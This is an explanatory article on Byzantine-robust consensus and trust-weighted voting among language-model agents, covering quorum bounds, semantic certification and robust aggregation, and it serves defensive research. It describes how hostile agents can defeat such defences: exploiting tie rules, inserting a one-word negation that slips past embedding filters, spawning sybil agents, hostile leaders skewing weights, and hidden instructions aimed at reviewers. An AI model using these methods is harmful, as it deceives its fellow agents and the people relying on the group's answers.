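# Trust-weighted voting and Byzantine-robust consensus among language-model agents

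## Faulty and hostile agents in a group that votes

Byzantine-robust consensus is an area of distributed computing that deals with groups in which some members may fail in arbitrary ways, including by lying. Trust-weighted voting, a related idea from reputation systems, counts some members' votes more than others. Researchers now apply both to groups of language-model agents, which are language models that receive messages, produce answers and send messages to other participants. Developers put several agents on one question because a pooled answer is often better than a single one, but pooling also lets every member influence the result, including one that is wrong or that someone has set up to mislead the others.

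### How a group reaches an answer

In most such systems, each agent first answers on its own. The agents may then exchange messages for some rounds and revise their answers. Finally, an aggregation rule turns the separate answers into one group answer. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) formalizes this process. Agent i gives a first answer y(i,0). In round t, it reads its neighbors' answers from round t − 1 and gives a new answer y(i,t). After T rounds, a voting function returns the most frequent answer. A plain majority vote is the case T = 0.

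*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on a school math problem about concert tickets. Each ticket costs $40, with 5% off each one beyond the tenth, and a customer buys twelve. The correct total is $476, for ten tickets at $40 and two at $38. A hasty reader takes 5% off all twelve and gets $456. Suppose seven agents work on this problem. A, B, C and D answer $476. E and F, which run on weaker models, answer $456. G is hostile and answers $456 on purpose.

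Under majority vote, the group answers 476 by four votes to three. Under debate, each agent reads the others' answers and reasoning before voting. If E notices its mistake, the majority for 476 grows to five against two. If D is instead persuaded to switch to 456 and no other agent changes its answer, the group answers wrongly by four votes to three. A coordinator model reads all seven answers and writes its own. It doesn't have to follow the majority, so a well-written argument for 456 can persuade it, and a faulty coordinator can give a wrong answer even when all seven agents are right.

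Choi and colleagues measured all three arrangements with five honest agents. On arithmetic, copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 99% by majority vote, 76% after two rounds of debate and 43% when a central agent merged the answers in each of two rounds. A single copy averaged 81%. The gaps were narrower on the other benchmarks, and debate scored slightly higher than voting on medical questions. But voting had the highest average over seven benchmarks for both models in their main comparison.

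Their explanation is a model in which an agent keeps a tally for each answer and gives an answer with probability proportional to its tally. Suppose an agent has a tally of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so it answers correctly with probability 3/5. It reads one answer from a peer with the same tallies and adds that answer to its own count. Its expected probability of being right is now 3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6, which is still 3/5. A process with this property is called a martingale. In this model, debate changes individual agents' chances of being right without changing the average. This result depends on honest peers, however. If the peer always sends the wrong answer, the tally becomes 3 against 3, and the probability drops to 1/2.

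In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), debate in groups of three agents brought a limited improvement over the initial vote, but it consistently increased the number of questions on which all three agreed on a wrong answer. Unanimity after debate is therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer than it looks.

### What counts as a Byzantine fault

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Generals of the Byzantine army surround a city and must agree on a common plan by messenger. Loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, while the traitors "may do anything they wish". The story represents a computer system in which a broken component sends conflicting information to different parts of the system. Lamport later wrote, in a note on the paper, that his main reason for writing it was to give the problem its new name; the three had published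 the basic result in 1980.

A Byzantine agent is a participant that may deviate from the protocol in any way, by mistake or on purpose. Three milder problems are easy to confuse with Byzantine behavior.

A crashed agent stops responding. If G crashes, the ticket vote is four to two, and the others can notice that G hasn't voted. Lamport and colleagues observe that engineers often assume a computer may fail to respond but will never respond incorrectly, because protecting against that kind of failure takes far fewer resources.

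An honest but mistaken agent follows the protocol and gets the answer wrong, as E and F do. Majority voting works well against such errors when agents make different mistakes, but poorly when they run on the same underlying model and make the same one.

A persuasive but mistaken agent is also honest, but it harms other agents' votes as well. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave one agent of three a false passage relevant to the question and told none of them to deceive. Debate in such groups was never significantly better than a majority vote among three independent samples with the same exposure, and on moral-judgment questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. Debate helped only when two or all three agents had read the false passage, by up to 24 points over the vote. The misinformed agent did its harm by dissenting more often,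 not by being unusually persuasive. Peers who disagreed with it switched to its answer no more often than to any other dissenter's.

Other experiments give rough estimates of this effect. In one set-up of *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of a small model debated whether an answer was correct, and when they disagreed at the start, wrong peers swayed the correct agent in 35–40% of cases. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that began in a correct majority finished with the right answer over 97% of the time, whereas a wrong majority suppressed independent correction. Promising agents a reward for right answers does not seem to help. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), such a prompt did not significantly reduce switches from right to wrong answers, and in many cases there were more of them.

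Lamport and colleagues state openly that majority voting makes a system reliable if all the non-faulty processors produce the same output from the same input. This assumption matters for borrowed defenses because working language models, unlike working circuits, often produce different outputs from the same input. A and E have already disagreed about the tickets without either of them breaking a rule. The number of honest agents in a group is therefore only an upper limit on the number of honest agents that are right.

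### Three participants and one traitor

With three generals, a single traitor can make agreement impossible. One general, the commander, sends an order to two lieutenants, who tell each other what they received. Lamport and colleagues require that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

Suppose a loyal commander orders an attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 now has conflicting messages, and he has to attack because the commander is loyal.

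Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He sends "attack" to Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2, who faithfully reports what he heard. Lieutenant 1 holds exactly the same two messages as before. He cannot tell the situations apart, so he attacks. Lieutenant 2 has a direct order to retreat and a report of an attack, and the same reasoning obliges him to retreat. Two loyal lieutenants have done opposite things. (Lamport and colleagues warn their readers to distrust informal arguments of this sort, and refer them to the rigorous proof in the 1980 paper.)

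The general bound follows by a trick. Suppose some procedure let 3f generals withstand f traitors. Three generals could then divide the parts among themselves, each playing f of them, and so withstand one traitor among three. That is impossible. So a group of n that is to withstand f traitors needs

n ≥ 3f + 1.

Here f is the fault bound, the largest number of Byzantine members that the protocol can withstand. Four generals can withstand one traitor, and seven can withstand two. In the four-general case, the commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant relays what he received to the other two, and each takes the majority of the three values he now holds. If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant holds the true order twice and one false report. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants hold the same three values and reach the same result.

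The bound assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can detect a missing message. It also assumes that messages are unsigned, so a traitor can misreport what someone else told him, and that traitors may tell any lie, including different lies to different generals. With signatures that nobody can forge, a solution exists for any number of traitors, because the generals can detect a commander who signs conflicting orders. If all agents read one shared transcript, a sender cannot tell different peers different things, so the example above no longer applies. Whether a group of language-model agents needs 3f + 1 members therefore depends on how its members communicate, and quorum rules, which set how many matching votes settle a decision, have to take this into account.

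### Safety, liveness and validity

Computer scientists divide group agreement into separate properties. Safety means honest agents never decide on different values. Liveness means they eventually decide. Validity means the decided value meets a stated condition, such as having been proposed by an honest agent. The first condition on the lieutenants is a safety condition, and the second is a form of validity.

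Agents can satisfy safety, liveness and validity and still be wrong. If the seven agents settle on 456, they meet all three conditions, because E is honest and proposed 456. Lamport and colleagues did not see this as a problem. They argued that a few traitors could swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals were almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan could be called bad. That argument is reasonable for a choice between attack and retreat, but it does not apply to a question with one correct answer.

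Groups of language-model agents can fail to agree even when none of them is hostile. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. The agents had no stake in which number they chose. In every round, each agent proposed a value with a short justification, read the others' messages, and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. Success required all honest agents to hold the same number, and at least one of them to have started with it. Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without a hostile agent succeeded. The larger of the two models succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Mentioning in the prompt that Byzantine agents might exist cut the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

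Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four hostile agents to eight honest ones. Success fell further, mostly because of lost liveness, meaning that the groups ran out of time. They seldom stopped on a bad outcome. The stopping rule helps explain this, because with four hostile agents in a group of twelve, all eight honest agents have to vote to stop, so one hesitant agent is enough to keep the game going.

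These failures do not refute the 3f + 1 bound. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with fifteen honest agents and also saw groups fail well inside the region where the bound permits agreement. They argue that the theorem guarantees only that a correct algorithm exists, and that a prompt asking a model to move toward the others is not such an algorithm. Both studies used small open models, of 3 to 14 billion parameters, and stronger ones may well do better. The two studies' success rates are not directly comparable, because Anand and Pappas count any common value as "valid" consensus, whoever first proposed it.

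### Three grades of adversary

The theorem assumes the worst possible traitor. Experiments have to use a particular kind of faulty or hostile agent, and those in the literature fall into three levels of severity.

An erring model is a weak but honest model that is often wrong, like E and F. A scripted attacker is hostile but follows a fixed plan. It sends 456 with complete confidence, whatever the other agents do. An adaptive adversary knows or learns the defense and chooses its messages or timing accordingly. If the rule discards extreme values, the adversary would send 456, which two honest agents already support, rather than 9,000. If the rule gives reliable agents more trust weight (a number that sets how much an agent's answer counts), the adversary might answer correctly for a long time before attacking.

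Researchers use the word "Byzantine" for all of these, but *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "faulty" agents, which follow the protocol but make errors, from "adversarial" agents, which do not follow it.

| Study | Agents that the study calls Byzantine | Number | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | A weaker model with the same helpful prompt as the rest | 6 of 7 | Erring model |
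| Lee and colleagues | Two weak models, and one agent that replays stored weak-model answers with a stated confidence of 1.0 | 3 of 7 | Erring models and a scripted attacker |
| Anand and Pappas | Agents with instructions to push the value high or low | For instance, 9 beside 15 honest | Scripted attacker |
| Berdoz and colleagues | Agents with instructions to disrupt, which read the history and adjust, but must send everyone the same message | 1 to 4 beside 8 honest | Between scripted and adaptive |

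The shares in the table measure different things. Zheng and colleagues compare their "85.7% fault rate", six agents of seven, with the classical limit of one third. But in one of their fully connected groups, the seven agents were right 70% of the time before any exchange, so the six "Byzantine" agents must have averaged at least 65% accuracy even if the strong agent was always right. In another version, with different models, the six were always wrong, but none was trying to mislead the others. For each task, the researchers picked ten questions because strong models do well on them and weak models do badly. Lee and colleagues later ran the same method with agents that lied about their confidence, and average accuracy fell in every configuration they tried, even with one liar among seven.

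Anand and Pappas added a filter that discards the highest and lowest proposals, and it kept working even when the hostile agents exceeded the classical limit. They do not claim to have overcome the theorem, which guarantees only that some sufficiently strong adversary would succeed beyond that limit. Their attackers did not know about the filter and pushed toward the extremes. Anand and Pappas concede that an attacker that stayed within the range of honest proposals could evade it.

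Whether a group is within the bound can depend on the definition of Byzantine. The seven agents with the concert tickets have the same make-up as the main groups of Lee and colleagues, with four strong agents, two weak and one hostile. A group of seven can withstand two Byzantine members. If only the hostile agent, G, counts as Byzantine, then f is 1 and the group is within the bound, but if the weak agents, E and F, count as well, then f is 3, which is too many.

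Even a clear definition does not settle who belongs to the group. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, that a threat model has to state what the attacker can control. They add that a claim that a system can tolerate some fraction of malicious agents is incomplete unless the system defines who counts as a member. Some systems let agents create more agents while they run. If G can add two agents that repeat its answer, 456 wins the ticket vote five to four.

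## What a quorum guarantees when the votes are written in language

A quorum is a group of members large enough that their matching votes settle a decision. Designers of fault-tolerant systems make quorums large enough that any two share an honest member. The system then cannot reach two different decisions, even if its Byzantine members vote for both.

### Why two quorums overlap

For n = 3f + 1 members, the usual quorum is 2f + 1. Two quorums contain 4f + 2 votes between them, but the group has only 3f + 1 members, so the number that voted in both is at least

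(2f + 1) + (2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1.

Any two quorums share at least f + 1 agents. At most f of these are Byzantine, so at least one is honest. An honest agent votes for only one value, so both quorums must support the same value. For example, with seven agents and f = 2, a quorum is five votes, and any two quorums share at least three agents, of which at most two are Byzantine.

A simple majority is not enough. Suppose A, B and C vote for 476 while D, E and F vote for 456. G can tell the first three that it votes for 476 and the other three that it votes for 456. Each side then counts four votes out of seven and treats the question as settled. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) gives the general rule for a quorum of q votes. Any two quorums share at least 2q − n members, and this number must exceed f. But q can be no larger than n − f, because the f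 Byzantine members may refuse to vote. Both conditions can hold only if n ≥ 3f + 1, the same bound as in the Byzantine generals problem.

The derivation assumes that an honest member never votes for two values in the same decision. An ordinary program can easily follow this rule, but a language model may vote for 476, read a persuasive message and then vote for 456. The software around the model therefore has to record its vote and block a second one.

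A quorum of five also guarantees that at least three honest agents voted for the result, but not that they were right. In the original ticket vote, 476 has four votes and 456 has three, so the group makes no decision. If C and D switch to 456, the wrong total gets a valid quorum of five votes, four of them from honest agents.

He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, call this kind of error by an honest agent an epistemic fault. They add two upper limits to the fault bound, each holding at a chosen level of confidence. The first, e, limits how many honest agents endorse the same wrong answer, and the second, u, limits how many fail to support a right one. A wrong answer can then collect up to f + e votes, so the quorum has to be larger than that. A right answer may get as few as n − f − u votes, so the quorum can be no larger than that.

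In the ticket vote, f = 1, e = 2 and u = 2. The quorum must be more than three and at most four, so only four works. If D also made the same mistake as E and F, 456 would reach that quorum. If the question had several acceptable answers, the group would also need its quorums to overlap, which takes five votes here. Developers can estimate e and u from test cases, but they can't learn from ordinary test cases how many honest agents G could persuade.

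Discussion before the vote can also make a quorum look stronger than it is. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026) gives an example with five agents, each of which is wrong with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance that all five give the wrong answer is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If they average their views before voting, they always vote unanimously, and they are wrong whenever at least three of them started out wrong, which happens 16% of the time. Their unanimous vote is then no more reliable than a simple majority vote taken before the discussion.

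### When two answers count as the same vote

Ordinary consensus protocols compare votes byte by byte. This works because honest programs with the same input produce the same output. Honest language models may write the same answer as "$476", "476 dollars" or "ten tickets at 40 and two at 38". A byte-by-byte comparison would count these as three different votes, so the group needs a rule for deciding which answers match.

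The safest rule relies on the form of the answer. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) treats two multiple-choice answers as equivalent if they select the same option, and two math answers as equivalent if their final results are mathematically equal, regardless of the reasoning. Every honest agent that applies such a rule gets the same count.

For free text, developers often use another language model as a judge. *D-Mem* (2026), a memory system for agents, uses one to check whether at least two of three answers have the same meaning, so that "Jan 2023" matches "January 2023". In *TACT-Bench* (2026), a GPT-4.1 judge compared pairs of short descriptions, such as reports of damage to a product, and agreed with human annotators on 91% of 100 pairs. Checking a quorum of five answers takes at least four comparisons. If each comparison had an independent 91% chance of being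 right, all four would be right only 69% of the time.

A judge model also weakens the overlap argument, which depends on all honest members counting the same votes in the same way. If each agent runs its own judge, one may find a quorum where another finds none. An adaptive attacker can also word its messages to mislead the judge that reads them.

### Certified semantic agreement

Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, built a protocol that tries to certify agreement on meaning as well as on a label. Their agents check claims about climate change against a set of evidence. A round goes as follows:

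1. Each agent broadcasts a verdict ("support", "refute" or "insufficient"), its confidence, the evidence it cites and a written rationale. The method of broadcast ensures that all honest agents receive the same set of proposals.
2. The protocol groups the proposals by verdict and takes the largest group. If this group has fewer than 2f + 1 members, the round ends without a decision.
3. An encoder, a small language model, turns each proposal in the group into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents a text as a direction in space. Texts with similar meanings should point in similar directions. The protocol then looks for a semantic core of at least 2f + 1 proposals that lie within 0.65 radians (about 37 degrees) of a central one.
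4. If there is a core, the protocol averages its embeddings in a way that limits the pull of outliers, rounds the result and computes a short digest from it. If there is no core but one verdict leads by at least one vote, the digest covers only the verdict.
5. Agents sign the digest. Signatures from 2f + 1 different agents form a certificate that an outsider can check later.

Xu and colleagues ran this protocol with ten agents, all copies of GPT-4o mini, of which two were hostile. A certificate therefore needed five signatures, so at least three came from honest agents. Two groups of five out of ten may have no agent in common, so agreement depends on the broadcast in step 1 and not on quorum intersection. Across 50 claims, the protocol reached a decision in 90% of rounds, and in 92% when the attackers could read the honest messages before writing their own. It found a semantic core in almost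 three quarters of all rounds.

One of the certificates was for a verdict that most honest agents had rejected. Five of the eight honest agents had chosen "insufficient" and three had chosen "support". Both attackers chose "support", which made the vote five to five, and the protocol's fixed rule for ties favored "support". Winning outright would have taken a third attacker. An attacker that knows the tie rule can aim for this result. Xu and colleagues now recommend always requiring a lead of at least one vote, which rules out decisions by tie-break.

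Requiring a lead of more than f votes gives a stronger guarantee, because the winning verdict would be ahead among honest agents even without the f hostile votes. With two attackers, the required lead is three votes, and the share of rounds with a decision dropped to 72%, or 64% when the attackers read the honest messages first.

Xu and colleagues also proved that the semantic core adds no decisions at this level of safety. To guarantee an honest majority, the core must have more than (n + f)/2 members, which means seven of ten. All other verdicts have at most three votes, so the winner leads by at least four. A plain count of verdicts that required a lead of four would also accept the winner. In their test, the two methods reached decisions on the same claims.

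Even if a certificate always matched the honest agents' preferred verdict, it would not guarantee that the verdict was true, because that verdict differed from the dataset's label on 14 of the 50 claims.

### Nearly the same words, opposite meanings

One agent may write "The discount applies only beyond the tenth ticket" and another "The discount applies not only beyond the tenth ticket". These sentences differ by one word and contradict each other. If every agent must also state the total in a separate field, the protocol can usually tell the two apart in step 2, because their totals are 476 and 456. But an attacker can enter the correct total, 476, and attach the false rule. The group then certifies the right total with a wrong reason, and an agent that later relies on that reason will overcharge or undercharge the next customer.

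Xu and colleagues tested attacks of this kind. Their attackers kept the honest verdict and cited real evidence, but either changed the scope of the conclusion or replaced the reasoning. In a pilot with 40 such attacks on ten claims, 70% to 100% of the attacks entered the semantic core, depending on their type. Every round ended with a certificate that covered corrupted reasoning. One attacker voted "refute" while arguing that the evidence supported the claim, and its text also entered the core. The attacks in the first version of the study had not revealed this weakness because the attackers that read the honest messages always chose a different verdict, so step 2 removed them.

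A larger comparison measured how many of 200 attacks each method could catch if allowed to reject 5% of honest proposals. The encoder caught 0–8%. A much simpler test, which measures how many words a proposal shares with the other proposals, caught 38–80%. However, the simple test does not help with the sentences about the discount, because they share seven of eight distinct words, an overlap of 88%. An honest paraphrase, "Only tickets eleven and twelve are cheaper", shares one word out of thirteen with the true sentence, or 8%. An attacker that copies the honest vocabulary and inserts a "not" would therefore pass more easily than an honest agent with its own style. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but did not test such an attacker.

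The paper attributes the encoder's failure to the wide variation among honest agents. One honest rationale in ten lay at least 0.99 radians from the honest center, well outside the permitted 0.65, while the typical attack lay 0.58 to 0.85 radians away. A stricter limit would have removed many honest proposals along with the attacks. When agents gave answers of at most six words instead of a free rationale, the typical honest distance fell from 0.43 to 0.02 radians, while the typical attack stayed near 0.68. But there is little need for an encoder when answers are that similar, because the text can be compared directly.

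These experiments were small and used one older model, and the test of answer formats covered only eight claims. They still suggest that developers gain more by restricting how agents may vote than by improving the measure of similarity. A text comparison also gives every honest agent exactly the same result. When Xu and colleagues reran the encoder on the same texts, its numbers differed by up to 3.6 × 10⁻⁷. That is harmless for most purposes, but it can change a digest completely if it pushes a number across a rounding boundary.

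### Voting on a single proposal

Another way to avoid the matching problem is to have one agent write a proposal and the others approve or reject it. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) applies this to agents that manage cloud infrastructure. In one example, an agent trying to free disk space decides to delete a folder of "active" backups that contains the only usable ones. The command is well formed and the agent has permission to run it, so conventional checks let it through.

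In their system, the proposing agent submits the change with the observations behind it. A control program estimates how much damage the change could do and selects reviewers from different model families and with different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. Each reviewer works in isolation and signs a record containing its vote and digests of the exact proposal and evidence, so the signature cannot be reused for another proposal.

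The quorum here is an amount of voting weight. The control program multiplies each approving reviewer's trust weight by a score for how reliable that vote is likely to be, adds up the results, and compares the sum with a threshold that rises with the risk. Some reviewers can veto a dangerous change. Only a separate gate can carry out changes, and it first checks the signatures, the choice of reviewers and the sum.

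He and Yu tested the system on synthetic scenarios, running each one five times. The scenarios held back for the final test included 120 unsafe changes. The system approved 0.3% of the unsafe changes, or about two in 600 trials, and rejected 3.1% of the safe ones. An agent that reviewed its own proposal approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes. A quorum of reviewers that all ran on the same model approved 21.0%, so the extra votes did not improve on the single agent.

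Unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% to 8.4% in a simulation where the diverse reviewers' errors became fully correlated. The scenarios came from templates, and He and Yu wrote the safety rules that determined the labels, so a real system may perform worse than these figures. Their experiments did not measure what a hostile reviewer could do.

He and Yu distinguish two claims. The first is that no change can take effect without the required signatures. Cryptography guarantees this if the gate works correctly, and knowing the rules doesn't help an adversary get around it. The second is that approved changes are safe. This claim is statistical, and it holds only as long as the reviewers keep making errors at the estimated rates. Hidden instructions in the proposal could change those rates, because every reviewer has to read it.

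### Groups that never reach a quorum

Quorums can also fail because too few agents settle on anything. Berdoz and colleagues found this to be the main problem, even without attackers, when agents had to agree on a number between 0 and 50. They ran groups of four, eight and sixteen agents on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, with 25 runs for each set-up. Groups of four reached a valid agreement in 46.6% of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. A simple rule such as "take the lowest proposal" would have solved the task in one round.

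Berdoz and colleagues combined eight honest copies of Qwen3-14B with attackers. They report that a single attacker was enough to make successful agreement collapse, and in some set-ups all 25 runs ended without a decision. Few groups settled on an invalid result, which is encouraging for safety. However, the attackers followed a single strategy, and they had been told that an endless game was as good as a wrong result. An attacker that wants the group to choose a particular number would behave differently.

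The votes in this game also differed from those in a classical quorum because a vote to stop did not name a number. Two thirds of the agents could therefore vote to stop while the honest ones still held different numbers, and quorum intersection would not prevent it.

Part of the trouble may be that small models do not stick to a decision. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) compared groups of 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with groups of 32-billion-parameter ones in 72 matched settings. The smaller models reached agreement but repeatedly left it. The larger models hardly changed their positions after agreeing.

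Newer models have not entirely removed the problem. In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) gave groups of GPT-5.6 and Claude agents a staffing problem in which each agent knew a different fact. The group's answer was the median of its members' estimates. When four agents could explain their estimates to each other, 92% of groups both agreed and found the right answer. A harder version gave six agents facts that included a duplicate and a cancelled contract. With explanations, 68% of groups had an accurate median, but only 42% reached agreement. When agents exchanged only numbers, 15% of groups agreed on a wrong answer.

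The results varied greatly between models. On the harder task, groups of Claude Sonnet succeeded in all 40 runs with explanations, whereas the three GPT-5.6 models succeeded in between two and five of 40. Gao did not tell the agents to agree and asked them for little reasoning, so the figures probably understate what the agents can do. The experiment included no attackers.

### Why success against a Byzantine majority does not refute the bound

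Some systems give right answers even when most of their agents are Byzantine, which is above the one-third limit. These systems must be using more than the votes to reach their answers.

Suppose a designer claims that a rule using only the seven answers to the ticket question can withstand four hostile agents. If A, B and C are honest and answer 476, and the other four are hostile and answer 456, the rule has to return 476. If the answers are the same but A, B and C are the hostile ones and the other four are honest, it has to return 456. No rule can do both, because its input is identical in the two cases. Better communication does not help, even if all messages are signed and everyone reads the same transcript. A system that succeeds against a hostile majority must have other information, or its attackers must be weaker than assumed here.

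The classical bound assumes that the group has no member that everyone can trust. For this reason, the method of *Persuasion from Within* (2026) could not include one version of the confidence-weighted protocol by Zheng and colleagues. That version needs access to the internal activations of every agent, including Byzantine ones, and a global aggregator that selects the answer with the highest average confidence. An attacker that runs its own model would not provide this access, and a hostile aggregator could return any answer.

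The bound on hostile members also applies to everyone who takes part in the decision. Some systems separate the agents that write answers from those that judge them. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes one such system, DecentLLMs, which needs an honest majority among its evaluators. Such a system may tolerate many bad writers, but the bound then applies to the evaluators. Systems that weight agents by their record similarly depend on someone having judged the earlier answers correctly.

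The bound also concerns the worst possible attacker. The scripted attackers in Anand and Pappas and the weak but well-meaning models in Zheng and colleagues are both far from that worst case.

The most important difference is in the task. The generals cannot look up whether attack or retreat is correct, so they can require only that the decision reflect the loyal generals' wishes. The ticket question has an answer that a calculator can check. With a reliable check, the group needs only one agent to answer 476, and six hostile agents cannot stop the group from finding that answer. He and Yu note that a classical protocol may require every proposal to pass a test before members can vote for it, as long as all honest members get the same result from the test. But if several proposals pass, as several repair plans for a server might, the members still need a quorum to choose one.

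Many questions people ask language models have no such test, so a judge model has to estimate which answer is best. The number of hostile agents then matters less than the quality of the judge, because G needs only one argument for 456 that the judge rates above the correct one, rather than four votes.

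## Leaders, evaluators and robust averages

Designers have tried to avoid depending on a single judge model by spreading the judging over several agents. In leader-based systems, one agent proposes an answer and the others vote on it. In DecentLLMs, a panel of evaluators, separate from the worker agents, scores every answer. The system then combines the scores with an average that limits the effect of false ones.

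### One agent proposes and the others vote

BlockAgents, which Chen, Li and colleagues published in 2024, was an early leader-based system for language models. It records decisions on a blockchain, a shared log that no single member can secretly alter. Jo and Park describe its procedure in their DecentLLMs paper, *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*. Workers write answers and evaluators judge them. Each evaluator tries to assemble a block containing its assessments and the resulting rewards, and the first to broadcast a valid block becomes the leader. The other evaluators debate this block for several rounds, and it enters the log if a majority votes for it. If the leader doesn't win a majority within a fixed number of rounds, the procedure restarts with a new leader. *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (2025),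 a survey, lists the mechanism as Proof-of-Thought.

A race to become leader rewards speed, so an attacker that makes up its assessments could finish before the evaluators that run a model, unless the test for a valid block detects the fabrication.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models Network*, replace equal votes with weighted ones. When agent i leads, it gives agent j the weight

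W(i,j) = αA(i,j) + βB(i,j), with α + β = 1.

Here A is j's share of all the quality points i has given out, and B is j's share of the trust points. If α and β are both 0.5, an agent with 20% of the quality points and 10% of the trust points has a weight of 0.15. The weights add up to 1.

The agent that receives the user's question becomes the leader and sends its answer to the others. Each follower also writes an answer, then votes 0 if it considers its own answer better and 1 otherwise. If the leader and the followers that voted 1 together hold more than two thirds of the total weight, the leader sends out a proof of the result. The followers check the proof and confirm it, and a second two-thirds majority makes the answer final. The leader can then adjust the weights for the next round.

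The overlap argument for quorums applies to weighted votes only if hostile agents hold less than a third of the weight. Luo and colleagues assume this in their proof of safety. But the leader assigns the weights, so a hostile leader could give most of the weight to its accomplices.

Their simulations do not settle how well the protocol resists attack. They define "consensus security" as the rate at which a leader's answer receives two thirds of the voting weight, whether or not the answer is right. They also drew the trust values from assumed distributions instead of computing them from behavior. Consensus security was higher when the trust values were more unequal, which is unsurprising because a proposal passes more easily when a few agents hold most of the weight.

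Fifteen volunteers also rated answers. Their satisfaction was 20.5% higher with the consensus protocol than with a single model, and 8.8% higher than with a group that had no such protocol. In a test on 20 traffic accidents, the volunteers gave the instructions chosen by four models an average of 92.25 points out of 100, compared with 86 to 88 for each model alone. This is good evidence that voting helped select better instructions, but none of the four models was hostile.

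### Delays and mediocre answers

Jo and Park point out two weaknesses of leader-based systems. First, a group can accept a mediocre answer when it already has better ones. Suppose seven agents have equal weights and rank the answers identically, and a follower rejects the leader's answer only if its own is better. If the leader has the third-best answer, that answer gets five of the seven votes, or 71%, and passes the two-thirds threshold. Under simple majority voting, even the fourth-best answer passes.

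Weights can help here, because the two agents with better answers can block the proposal if together they hold more than a third of the weight, but the group then has to try again.

The second weakness is the delay these retries cause. Two hostile leaders in a row delay a group by two rounds if the leader changes every round, and by six if each leader may try three times. Luo and colleagues estimate the chance of success within k attempts as 1 − (f/(3f + 1))ᵏ. With two hostile agents among seven, the chance that the first two leaders are hostile is (2/7)², or 8%. That is tolerable if the system picks leaders at random. An attacker that can predict the next leader, or can send its question to an agent of its choice, can do much better than chance.

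Lee and colleagues avoid leaders by having each agent filter its neighbors' answers. DecentLLMs avoids them by comparing all the answers at once, which requires a safe way to combine the evaluators' scores.

### Averages that limit false scores

Suppose four honest evaluators score an answer 8, 8, 7 and 9 out of 10, and a hostile one scores it 0. The honest scores average 8. The table compares four ways of combining all five scores.

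| Rule | Procedure | Result | False scores out of five that it can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the scores and divide by their number | 6.4 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the lowest and the highest score, then take the mean | 7.7 | 1 |
| Median | Sort the scores and take the middle one | 8 | 2 |
| Geometric median | Find the point with the smallest total distance to all scores | 8 | 2 |

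The last column reflects each rule's breakdown point, the share of false inputs at which an attacker can push the result as far as it likes. One false input is enough to do this to the mean, however large the group. The median and the geometric median have a breakdown point of 1/2, the highest possible for rules of this type. As long as more than half the scores are honest, the median stays between the lowest and the highest honest score.

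The geometric median equals the ordinary median when each evaluator gives one number, but the two can differ when evaluators score several criteria. Suppose three evaluators give an answer the scores (9, 1, 1), (1, 9, 1) and (1, 1, 9). Taking the median of each criterion gives (1, 1, 1), although every evaluator awarded a total of 11 points. The geometric median is about (3.7, 3.7, 3.7), which adds up to 11. It resists outliers because every vector of scores pulls on the result with the same strength, however far away it is.

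*RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) tested the geometric median on panels drawn from 13 open-weight judge models. Even without an attacker, the judges sometimes produced malformed output, which the software recorded as zeros. This happened in 3.4% of cases on one benchmark, and in 33% of the smallest judge's cases on that benchmark's multilingual questions. The researchers then replaced up to half of the scores with false ones. When the false scores looked plausible on each criterion but not in combination, the geometric median did about 19% better than the mean.

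They also report gains of up to three orders of magnitude against scores far outside the permitted scale, but a simple range check would remove such scores. With that check, one false score among five can move the mean by at most two points on a scale from 0 to 10. When judges make only small, unbiased random errors, the mean is the more accurate rule.

A breakdown point of 1/2 applies to each question separately, so it matters whether judges fail on the same questions. Acharya and colleagues measured correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 between judges' failures. If three judges each fail on 10% of questions and their failures are independent, at least two fail on 2.8% of questions. With a correlation of 0.5, this rises to at least 5.5%.

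*DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark for legal consultation, uses the median of three model judges' scores. If two judges find that an answer meets a requirement and the third disagrees, the median is 1, while the mean is 0.67, a score that no judge gave. When one judge comes from the same vendor as the model under test, the benchmark excludes that judge and takes the mean of the other two scores. With two scores, the median and the mean are identical, and neither limits the effect of a false score.

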